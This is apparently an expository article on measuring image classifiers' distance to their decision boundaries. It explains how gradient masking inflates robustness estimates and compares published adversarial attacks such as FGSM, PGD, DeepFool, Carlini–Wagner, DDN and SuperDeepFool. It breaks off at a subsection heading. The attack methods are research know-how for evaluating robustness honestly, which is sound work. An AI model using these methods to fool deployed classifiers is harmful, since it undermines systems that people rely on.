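# Estimating a classifier's distance to its decision boundary when gradients are masked

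## What the distance to a decision boundary is and how gradients enter its measurement

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed number of classes. Neural networks that classify ordinary test images very well can still change their answer after an alteration that a person can hardly see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced such alterations for every network and sample they studied, and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. The distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary is the size of the smallest alteration that changes the assigned class. This distance is one measure of how vulnerable the classifier is to such alterations at that input.

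The exact distance is generally intractable for deep networks (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*), so researchers estimate it, usually by following the network's gradient, which is how fast an output changes as each input coordinate changes. If the gradient carries no useful information about where the boundary lies, the search crosses the boundary too far from the input or never crosses it, so the estimated distance is too large and a fragile classifier looks robust.

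### Definitions

Let the input $x$ have $d$ coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so $d = 3072$. The network computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_c(x)$ into probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, which is also the one with the highest probability because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

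The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. For a given rival class, the margin function $g$ is the logit of the class predicted at the original input $x$ minus the logit of the rival. It is positive at $x$ and zero at the boundary between the two classes. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) defines this boundary as the set of all points where $g$ is zero. That set also contains points where a third class outscores both, so the two classes are not tied for the highest score there. These points don't affect the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, because on the straight line from $x$ to any of them, the third class ties with the predicted class first. The nearest zero over all rivals is therefore always a tie for the highest score.

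Size needs a norm. The $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation $r$ is its ordinary length, $\sqrt{r_1^2 + \dots + r_d^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, so a perturbation can alter every pixel slightly and still be small in $\ell_\infty$. With a norm chosen, the minimal distance is the solution of an optimisation problem, here in the form that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give it ($\hat{k}$ stands for the predicted class):

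$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x + r) \neq \hat{k}(x).$$

Published definitions of the distance differ in their constraints. Szegedy and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest image that the network assigns to one particular wrong class, and required every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues let pixels leave that range because they were studying the boundary's geometry and didn't need plausible images. Adding a constraint can increase the distance but never reduce it, so two papers can correctly report different values for the same image and network.

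### The linear case

For a linear margin function, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the problem has an exact answer:

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_*}$$

Here $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. It is the $\ell_2$ norm when distance is measured in $\ell_2$, and the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute weights) when distance is measured in $\ell_\infty$. To reach the boundary, a perturbation $r$ must satisfy $w \cdot r = -g(x)$. By Hölder's inequality, $|w \cdot r|$ is at most $\|w\|_* \|r\|$, so no perturbation smaller than $|g(x)|/\|w\|_*$ can reach the boundary, and some perturbation of exactly that size does.

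The function $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ equals $9 + 16 - 5 = 20$ at the point $(3, 4)$. The $\ell_2$ norm of the weights is 5, so the $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary is $20/5 = 4$. The perturbation that achieves it is $(-2.4, -3.2)$, which is parallel to the weight vector and leads to $(0.6, 0.8)$, where $g = 0$. The $\ell_1$ norm of the weights is 7, so the $\ell_\infty$ distance is $20/7 \approx 2.86$. The best $\ell_\infty$ perturbation changes both coordinates by $-20/7$. Its $\ell_2$ length is about 4.04, slightly more than the optimum of 4. The nearest boundary point depends on the norm, so an attack that is optimal for $\ell_\infty$ makes a slightly larger perturbation than necessary when measured in $\ell_2$.

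With several classes, one computes this ratio for each competing class and takes the smallest. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest logit. Suppose a network labels a picture "cat", and the "dog" logit is 2 lower and the "truck" logit is 3 lower. If the weight difference between "cat" and "dog" has length 1 and the one between "cat" and "truck" has length 3, the boundary with "dog" is at distance 2 and the boundary with "truck" is at distance 1.

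The gradient of a linear function is its weight vector $w$. For a nonlinear network, replacing $w$ with the gradient at the current point gives the estimate $|g(x)| / \|\nabla g(x)\|_*$. This estimate is accurate only as far as the network stays close to its linear approximation at that point, so practical methods take a step, recompute the gradient and step again. DeepFool (2015) repeats this until the class changes.

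### Why high dimension makes gradients necessary

One could try to estimate the distance without gradients by moving from the input in many random directions until the predicted class changes, then keeping the shortest distance found. This works well in two dimensions but fails in 3072, and the linear case shows why.

Let $u$ be a random direction of length 1 and $\theta$ the angle between $u$ and the weight vector. The walk along $u$ meets the boundary at $\ell_2$ distance $\Delta(x)/|\cos\theta|$, if we allow movement either way along the line. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $u$ add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so the average of $\cos^2\theta$ is $1/d$. A typical cosine therefore has size about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which makes a typical walk about $\sqrt{d}$ times the minimal distance. For $d = 3072$ this factor is about 55, and the median factor is about 82. If the nearest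 boundary point lies at distance 0.5, a walk 55 times as long changes the average pixel by about half the range from black to white.

Sampling more random directions barely helps, because the chance that one meets the boundary within ten times the minimal distance is about 3 in 100 million. The gradient gives the best direction outright, and a single backward pass through the network computes all 3072 of its components.

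Real networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the $\sqrt{d}$ scaling still holds if the boundary between each relevant pair of classes is flat enough. They also considered searches within a random subspace of dimension $m$, where the factor falls to $\sqrt{d/m}$. Their bounds for a single direction are loose. With their parameter $\delta$ at 0.05, the affine theorem allows anything from 0.3 to 33 times $\sqrt{d}$. The flatness condition also becomes very strict in that case. Their measurements on four trained networks agreed with $\sqrt{d/m}$ to within about 10% on average, but they tabulated subspaces only down to a hundredth of the full dimension and estimated the distances with a method like DeepFool. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, derived the same scaling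 for other kinds of random noise, for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

Szegedy and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify every training image, while Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built an artificial dataset in 100 dimensions with a single informative direction. The median distance to the trained network's boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 27.9 within a random three-dimensional subspace. The ratio of 11 is about twice what $\sqrt{d/m}$ predicts, which is not surprising for one fixed subspace of so few dimensions. In both cases, a researcher who relied on random sampling would miss the nearby boundary and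 report a distance far larger than the true one.

### Two gradient attacks

An attack is an algorithm that searches for a perturbation that changes the predicted class. Most attacks do this by increasing a loss function $L(x, y)$, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class $y$.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step of fixed size:

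$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

FGSM moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its slope. This is the $\ell_\infty$ solution for a linear classifier, so FGSM is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to raise a logistic regression model's error on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They attributed the increase to small effects adding up across coordinates. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ over $n$ coordinates, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the dimension while the $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$.

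Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test. Each round moves a small distance $\alpha$ along the sign of the current gradient, then projects the result back into the allowed region around $x$. In $\ell_\infty$, projection returns any coordinate that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to that limit. Researchers usually run PGD from several random starting points within the region.

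Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, but added that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. All the runs used gradients from the same network, so their agreement is weak evidence about any network whose gradients are misleading in the same way for every run.

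### What a result proves

If an attack changes the predicted class with a perturbation of size 0.9, the minimal distance to the decision boundary is at most 0.9. This upper bound holds even if the attack is poor, because running the classifier on the perturbed input confirms that the class changed. A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the boundary may be far away or the search may have gone in the wrong direction.

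A lower bound on the distance requires a proof that no perturbation below some size changes the class. Security claims rest on lower bounds, which attacks cannot provide. A statistical estimate does not prove a bound either. Goodfellow (2018) raises this objection ("an estimate of a bound is not a bound") in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. CLEVER is the best-known score of this kind and estimates a lower bound from sampled gradients.

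Papers that measure an upper bound on the distance tend to treat it as the distance itself when they report results. Mickisch and colleagues explain that they must fall back on an upper bound, then set the distance equal to whatever DeepFool returns. This may be harmless for comparing stages of one network's training, provided the attack works equally well at each stage. Assuming that the attack works equally well is a much bigger assumption when the networks being compared differ in how useful their gradients are.

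### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that exist, without moving the decision boundary farther away. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to defences that produce a model without useful gradients. The paper gives the example of replacing a network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored example and so has no slope to follow.

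Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this by training a substitute model on the labels the target returned for their inputs, computing FGSM perturbations on the substitute and testing them on the target. One target was an MNIST network whose training had included FGSM examples with $\varepsilon = 0.15$. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of inputs when it used the target's own gradients and on 38.54% when it used the substitute's. If the target's gradients pointed towards its boundary, the direct attack should have done at least as well. Judged by the direct attack alone, robustness would have been about 90%, but the substitute attack showed that it was at most about 61%. When the training examples used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ instead, both attacks succeeded on less than 1.5% of inputs.

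According to Goodfellow (2018), a gradient can be useless because it is too small, points in the wrong direction, is too noisy, or comes with a badly conditioned Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Each of these problems damages a distance estimate differently.

A masked gradient can be too small. If the software reports $(0.3, 0.4)$ at the earlier point $(3, 4)$, where the true gradient is $(3, 4)$, the linear formula gives $20/0.5 = 40$. A step of that length does change the class, so 40 is a valid upper bound, but it is ten times the true distance. The direction is still right, so searching back along the same line finds the crossing at 4. If the gradient is exactly zero, there is no line to search. FGSM returns the original image unchanged, and PGD never leaves its starting point. Zero gradients occur in ordinary trained models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers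 for marks on ballots, found two networks that had become so confident that floating-point arithmetic rounded their gradients to zero.

Following a gradient that is at an angle $\theta$ to the true one overestimates the distance by a factor of $1/|\cos\theta|$. In two dimensions the error is often small. For example, moving from $(3, 4)$ along $x_1$ alone reaches the boundary after a distance of $20/3 \approx 6.7$ instead of 4. In 3072 dimensions, a direction unrelated to the true gradient is no better than a random one and overestimates the distance by a factor of 55 or more. Searching back along the same line does not reduce this error.

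Noise in the gradient makes successive steps cancel. *Keep It Real* (2025), which examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, tests how much information such a gradient still carries. For one defence, replacing the gradient with random noise gave comparable results, which suggests that the real gradient had been contributing very little.

With bad conditioning, the slope is correct at the point itself but changes much faster in some directions than in others. A step long enough to make progress in the slow-changing directions overshoots in the fast-changing ones, so no single step size suits them all.

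Gradient masking can be unintentional. It is usually called obfuscated gradients when it follows necessarily from how a defence is built, but training alone can also cause masking, as can rounding. Masking also occurs outside neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports it in one type of kernel classifier, where an attack that used only the model's outputs outperformed PGD.

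### How the error reaches a published score

Papers rarely report the distance for each image and instead report one of two summaries. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every perturbation within a budget $\varepsilon$. The mean distance is the average of $\Delta(x)$ over the test set. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, use the mean distance and contrast it with the margin of a support vector machine, which is the smallest distance over all training points.

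Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, argue that the mean distance is more informative than robust accuracy. A model that fails only when perturbations nearly reach the budget and one that fails under the smallest perturbations both have a robust accuracy of 0%, but their mean distances differ. They also note that robust accuracy is easy to compare across models once the attack and the budget are fixed, which probably explains its popularity.

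Attacks can only estimate robust accuracy, but the field's terminology blurs the difference between the quantity and its estimate. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) attributes to Mądry and colleagues a definition of robust accuracy as accuracy under a fixed-step PGD attack. Under that definition, a model counts as robust if masked gradients make the attack fail. It is better to keep the quantity separate from its estimate. The 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) that Mądry and colleagues reported against their strongest attacks are upper bounds on robust accuracy at the budgets they tested.

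Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and their true distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. At a budget of 0.5, six images are safe, so robust accuracy is 60%, and the mean distance is 0.62. Now suppose that, because of misleading gradients, the attack finds a distance of 0.9 instead of 0.2 for one image and 1.1 instead of 0.4 for another. Both numbers are valid upper bounds, but measured robust accuracy rises to 80% and the measured mean distance to 0.76, while the smallest distance remains 0.1.

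The size of the error in robust accuracy depends on the budget, because an image counts wrongly only when the budget falls between its true and its reported distance:

| Budget | Robust accuracy from true distances | Robust accuracy from reported distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 30% |
| 1.15 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 0% |

*Keep It Real* argues that if a model consistently fails at large budgets, its robustness at smaller ones is more likely to be genuine. This inference can be weak. The attack breaks all ten images at a budget of 1.25 (bottom row), but the robustness figure at 0.5 is still 20 points too high.

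When an attack finds no adversarial example for an image, there is no distance to average. Robust accuracy counts the image as safe, but a researcher computing a mean distance has to choose how to handle it. Mickisch and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the image and rerun DeepFool until it succeeds, which keeps every image in the average but makes some of the distances loose upper bounds. Leaving the failures out is simpler, but if the attack had failed on the images at 0.2 and 0.4, the mean over the remaining eight would be 0.70, still above the true 0.62, because the omitted images were among the closest to the boundary.

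## Minimum-norm attacks: measuring the distance from above

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, while a fixed-budget attack such as PGD searches for the most damaging perturbation within a preset budget. Either attack gives an upper bound on the minimal distance when it succeeds, but only the minimum-norm attack is designed to minimize that bound. Its search may still stop past the boundary or reach the boundary somewhere other than the nearest point. Both happen even on networks with accurate gradients, so an inflated distance is not by itself evidence of gradient masking.

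### DeepFool

DeepFool applies the linear distance formula repeatedly, each time at the point it has just reached. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the following procedure, where $g_k$ is the margin function for a rival class $k$:

1. For every rival class, compute the margin $g_k$ and its gradient at the current point.
2. Divide $|g_k|$ by $\|\nabla g_k\|_2$ to estimate the distance to the boundary with class $k$.
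3. Take the class with the smallest ratio and step onto its linearised boundary: $x \leftarrow x - \dfrac{g_k(x)}{\|\nabla g_k(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g_k(x)$.
4. Run the network on the new point. Stop if the class has changed, and otherwise return to step 1.

The steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to reach the other side. They note that the procedure is greedy and may not converge to the smallest perturbation, and that with two classes it amounts to Newton's method for finding a zero of $g$.

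DeepFool's stopping rule alone can double the distance it reports. Suppose the input has a single coordinate $t$, the margin function is $g(t) = 2 - t - t^2$, and the search starts at $t = 0$. The margin there is 2 and the slope is $-1$, so DeepFool steps to $t = 2$, where the linear approximation reaches zero. The class has changed, since $g(2) = -4$, so it stops and reports a distance of 2 (2.04 with the extra 2%). But $g$ is already zero at $t = 1$, so the true distance is 1. The gradient was correct at the starting point, but the slope steepens from $-1$ at $t = 0$ to $-3$ at $t = 1$, and DeepFool computes it only once before stopping. Newton's method without the early stop would have continued to 1.2 and then 1.01.

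Bisection fixes this. The class at $t = 0$ is the original one and the class at $t = 2$ is different, so the boundary must cross the segment between them. Each step tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends have different classes, which halves the uncertainty. Here the first midpoint, $t = 1$, happens to lie on the boundary. In general, ten steps locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the segment's length, without using gradients.

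DeepFool was still a large improvement on earlier attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average ratio of the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm to the image's. For a small network on MNIST, DeepFool gave 0.20, the earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues 0.25, and FGSM 1.0. For GoogLeNet, which classifies photographs from ImageNet, DeepFool gave 0.0019 and FGSM 0.047, about 25 times as much. The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because every image received the same $\varepsilon$, large enough to cause 90% of them to be misclassified, and because FGSM is built for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Even so, it shows how badly a researcher can overestimate robustness by estimating the distance with an attack that does not try to minimise it.

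### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted stronger attacks because an attack that often fails may give a useless upper bound. They started from the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which replaces the hard constraint that the class must change with a penalty. The method minimises a weighted sum of the squared perturbation size and a loss for the desired wrong class, then repeats this with different weights until the adversarial example is as close as possible to the original input.

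The $\ell_2$ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack keeps this form but changes the penalty. For a target class $k$ it minimises

$$\|r\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq k} f_i(x+r) - f_k(x+r),\; 0\Big).$$

The penalty is the amount by which the highest competing logit exceeds the target's logit. It falls to zero at the boundary and stays at zero beyond it, so once the class has changed, the search minimises only the perturbation size and moves back towards the input.

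In the earlier example, where $g(t) = 2 - t - t^2$, the attack minimises $t^2 + c \max(g(t), 0)$. If $c = 0.5$, the minimum is at $t = 0.5$, where the class hasn't changed, because the penalty is too weak to offset the added distance. For every $c$ above $2/3$, the minimum is at $t = 1$, exactly on the boundary. The cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss) keeps falling beyond the boundary, so if we use it as the penalty instead, only $c = 4/3$ puts the minimum at $t = 1$, and $c = 10$ puts it near $t = 1.68$. The logit penalty makes the result much less sensitive to $c$, though the attack still has to find a value that is large enough. In a real network, a very large $c$ is also a problem because the penalty then dominates each gradient step and the distance term has little effect.

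The attack takes a lot of computation because it runs a full optimisation for each value of $c$ it tries. It also needs a target class. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class separately and keeping the closest result.

### DDN, FMN and FAB

DDN (decoupled direction and norm) removes the search over $c$, so one run replaces the series of runs that the Carlini–Wagner attack needs. It keeps a current radius and takes a gradient step of a set length, whatever the gradient's magnitude. It then projects the result onto the sphere of that radius around the original input. If the class has changed at the projected point, DDN shrinks the radius by a few per cent. Otherwise, it enlarges the radius. In the one-dimensional example, the radius would settle into a small oscillation around 1.

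DDN works only in $\ell_2$. FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends it to other norms and speeds up the early part of the search. Until FMN first crosses the boundary, it sets the radius from the linear estimate of the remaining distance.

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) builds on DeepFool's geometry. Each DeepFool step is the shortest from the current point, but the steps combined may not be the shortest perturbation of the original input. To address this, FAB projects both the current point and the original input onto the linearised boundary, then moves to a mixture of the two projections. When it finds a point with a different class, it moves partway back towards the original input and continues searching, whereas DeepFool stops. FAB has no penalty weight to tune, and it later became part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing robustness.

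### SuperDeepFool and the wrong direction

The perturbation leading to the nearest boundary point must be perpendicular to the boundary, and therefore parallel to the gradient of the margin function at that point. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) checked this condition in *SuperDeepFool* to find out what DeepFool gets wrong.

They first multiplied DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by factors below 1 and tested them on ResNet-18. If the perturbations ended at the boundary, the success rate would collapse as soon as the factor dropped below 1. It fell sharply only at about 0.9, so DeepFool typically overshoots by around a tenth of the perturbation's length. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end, which should be 1. It was 0.89 for a small network, 0.14 (an angle of about 82 degrees) for ResNet-18,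 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, a larger network.

SuperDeepFool corrects the angle by adding a projection step to DeepFool. It runs DeepFool until the class changes, computes the gradient $w$ of the margin at that point, and projects the perturbation found so far onto $w$. If the projected point still has the original class, DeepFool starts again from there. Otherwise, the attack ends.

Suppose the input is at the origin, the boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 20$, and the margin function curves between the two, so that DeepFool arrives at $(4, 2)$. This perturbation has length $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$. Projecting it onto the boundary's normal, $(3, 4)$, gives the nearest boundary point, $\frac{20}{25}(3, 4) = (2.4, 3.2)$, which has length 4. Bisection between the origin and $(4, 2)$ could not have found this point, because every point between them keeps the original class.

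On an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10, the median distance was 0.26 with DeepFool and 0.09 with SuperDeepFool. If DeepFool overshoots about as much on this network as on ResNet-18, shortening its perturbations by a tenth would correct the overshoot but only reduce the median to about 0.23, so most of the excess comes from the perturbations' direction. Adding bisection to DeepFool therefore improves the estimate but probably won't make it accurate.

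### Attacks that spend the whole budget

The loss that PGD maximises usually keeps rising beyond the boundary, so PGD tends to end at or near the limit of its budget. On $g(t) = 2 - t - t^2$, it returns a perturbation of size 1.5 with a budget of 1.5 and of size 3 with a budget of 3, and it fails with a budget of 0.9. The size of the perturbation reflects the budget and gives almost no information about the boundary. Each run shows whether the attack succeeded at that budget, and averaging this over many images gives a success rate.

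*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) calls any point on the decision boundary a flip point. For each input, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary search for the closest flip point by minimising the distance directly, subject to the two classes being tied. Their network distinguishes ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers that summarise each image instead of its pixels. For one image, minimising the loss for the wrong class within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 produced an adversarial example at distance 0.494, while the closest flip point was at 0.178.

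The two directions differed by only 12.7 degrees. On a flat boundary, that angle would add less than 3% to the distance, so nearly all of the excess was overshoot. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary confirmed that the line to the adversarial example crosses the boundary long before 0.494, so searching back along it would have removed most of the error. Another image lay 2.14 from its closest flip point. An attack with a budget of 0.5 cannot succeed on that image, and it would also fail if the boundary were at 0.51.

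Flip-point distances are also upper bounds, because the optimisation is not convex and the solver may miss a closer point. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran several solvers, which almost always agreed, though one type found a closer point for some images (fewer than 5%). A smooth two-class network with 200 inputs is also a much easier case than an image classifier working on pixels.

The same experiments show that the linear formula $|g| / \|\nabla g\|$ is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance. In the one-dimensional example, it gives twice the true distance. On the ship-and-plane network, it underestimated the distance by a factor of about 2 for images very close to the boundary and by a factor of 20 or more for some others. Searching along the gradient until the class changed was far more accurate, giving 1.06 times the flip-point distance on average. For 7% of images, though, the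 search left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

A fixed-budget attack can still measure distance if it is run at several budgets. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) start from some budget and double it after a failure or halve it after a success until they have one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then bisect between them. The smallest successful budget is an upper bound on the distance that no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of $\varepsilon$. This search is similar to bisecting along a line, except that the attack may find a new direction at every budget.

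Siedel and colleagues use a simpler method, taking very small PGD steps and stopping at the first change of class. The step size limits the accuracy because the attack can only stop after a whole number of steps. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can store is 1/255, or about 0.004. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had a mean $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.0052, only slightly more than that, so they chose steps of 0.0003. An attack that used the full 8/255 of the common budget would have reported about 0.031, six times as much.

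A second network was trained on data that included randomly altered images. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 0% for the standard network and 1.4% for the second, but the second network's mean distance was 0.0102, about twice the standard network's.

### How far attacks disagree on the same network

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran seven attacks on the same networks and reported the median $\ell_2$ distance each found. One of them, ALMA, adjusts its penalty weight during a single run.

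| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, adversarial training | MNIST, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.36 | 5.31 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.17 | none (4.63% success) |
| DDN | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.34 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.34 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.26 |
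| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.37 |

Every number is a valid upper bound for the images on which the attack succeeded, but within a column the largest is up to four times the smallest. Looser bounds inflate estimates of robust accuracy. For the adversarially trained ImageNet network (one trained on adversarial examples) at a budget of 1.0, more than half of the images would appear safe under DeepFool, but SuperDeepFool's median of 0.80 shows that fewer than half are.

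Running an attack for fewer iterations can also worsen its results. On the robust MNIST network, cutting ALMA from 1,000 iterations to 100 quadrupled its median distance, and FMN's success rate fell from 89% to 67.8%. Between different attacks, however, the amount of computation is a poor guide to accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini–Wagner attack used 90,000 gradient computations per image, while ALMA used 100 and SuperDeepFool used 25.

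An attack can overestimate the distance by different factors on different networks, which can distort comparisons between them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on SuperDeepFool's examples and the other on DDN's. SuperDeepFool gave mean distances of 1.06 and 0.81, which makes the first network 31% more robust. DDN, FAB and ALMA also gave larger distances for the first network, by between 22% and 39%. FMN gave 1.48 and 1.47, with identical medians, so a researcher who had run only FMN would have reported that the two training methods were equally good.

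These comparisons come from the developers of one of the attacks. Siedel and colleagues, who had no such stake, compared attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used software package, on 20 images and one network. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, ART's DeepFool and its repeated version of FGSM with early stopping often gave large distances, although both are meant to estimate the minimal distance. The simple small-step PGD was tighter on average. In $\ell_2$, ART's Carlini–Wagner attack tended to give the smallest distances but took about 40 times as long as PGD. ART's own versions of PGD and AutoAttack never stopped when the class changed, so Siedel and colleagues could not use them to measure distance. The sample is small, and the results may reflect ART's code as much as the algorithms.

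### AttackBench and the attacks recommended in 2025

AttackBench separates the algorithm from the code more systematically. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of published attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They recorded the closest adversarial example found at any point in a run, because some implementations return the last one even if an earlier one was closer. They then combined the smallest distances that any attack found for each image into an empirical best attack.

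They scored each attack by comparing its curve of robust accuracy against budget with the curve of this best attack. The curves end at $\varepsilon_0$, the largest distance the best attack needed for any image. The area under each curve is the attack's mean distance over the correctly classified images, with any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$. For two images with best distances of 1 and 2, $\varepsilon_0 = 2$ and the best mean is 1.5. An attack that finds distances of 1.5 and 2 has a mean of 1.75, so its score is $(2 - 1.75)/(2 - 1.5) = 50\%$, even though its mean is only 17% above the best mean. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best distance on every image.

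DDN came first in $\ell_2$ on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it scored 92.9%, as did APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Cinà and colleagues used the budget search described above to make APGD measure distance. FMN reached 90.8%. DeepFool scored 40.6% in the Foolbox library and 32.3% in ART. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Foolbox's DeepFool succeeded on every image with about 160 passes, while ART's used all 2,000 and succeeded on 78.1%. Some of the looseness that Siedel and colleagues observed may therefore come from ART's code. The rest comes from the algorithm, since even Foolbox's version scored only 67.2% on this network, against 98.0% for DDN.

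Scores in the middle of the ranking may be unreliable. By the stated definition, an attack that never succeeds should score zero. But one library's APGD, which ran a single forward pass on the undefended network and computed no gradient, scores 66.2% with a success rate of 5.2%, and the definition does not explain why. The attacks at the top succeed on almost every image, so the treatment of failures can hardly affect their scores.

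One of the nine networks has a defence that obfuscates gradients, and the attacks' scores on it differed widely. In $\ell_2$, DeepFool succeeded on between 92% and 100% of images, depending on the implementation, but scored about 1%. Two of FAB's three implementations also scored about 1%, with success rates of at least 94%, although FAB had scored almost 97% on the undefended network. Both attacks found adversarial examples, but nearly all of these were about as far away as the best attack's most distant one, or farther. A success rate near 100% therefore doesn't guarantee good distance estimates. On the same network, APGD scored up to 95.8% and DDN 83.2%. A likely reason for the difference is that DeepFool and FAB set their step size from the gradient's length, so a gradient that is too short makes them move much too far. DDN and APGD ignore its length, and Cinà and colleagues found that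 nearly all of the highest-ranked attacks rescale or project the gradient in this way.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as consistently the best attacks on both datasets. σ-zero minimises the number of changed input values, DDN is for $\ell_2$, and PDPGD did best in $\ell_1$ on CIFAR-10. APGD was among the leaders in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ but needed more computation than PDPGD. The recommendation is based on the AttackBench experiments, so it does not independently confirm them. SuperDeepFool was not in the benchmark, and its results are hard to compare with the ranking. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DDN's median perturbation on an ordinary ImageNet network was 0.17 when FAB and FMN reached 0.10, whereas AttackBench ranks DDN first on ImageNet.

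Cinà, Pintor and colleagues also warn against using library code without checking it. In $\ell_1$ on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its better implementations and 26% in ART. The 2024 experiments showed that ART did worse because it restarts the attack from five random points instead of one, which uses up the passes before the attack can test smaller budgets. On ImageNet in $\ell_2$, the attack's original code scored 36.2%, against 95.9% for another library's version, which used a different loss function by default.

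No attack reached 100% when averaged over the networks, so even the best one missed closer adversarial examples that others found. A researcher can run several attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image, as Siedel and colleagues do with two attacks per norm. This minimum is at least as accurate as the result of any single attack. If the attacks give widely different distances for an image, at least one of them greatly overestimated the distance.

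## Saturated outputs: defensive distillation and ballot classifiers

Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance does not help if they all follow the same gradient and the computer has rounded that gradient to zero. This can happen when a classifier is so confident that its softmax output saturates, giving the predicted class a probability indistinguishable from 1 and every other class a probability indistinguishable from 0. The logits still vary with the input and the decision boundary has not moved, but a loss computed from the probabilities looks flat.

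### How a confident prediction loses its gradient

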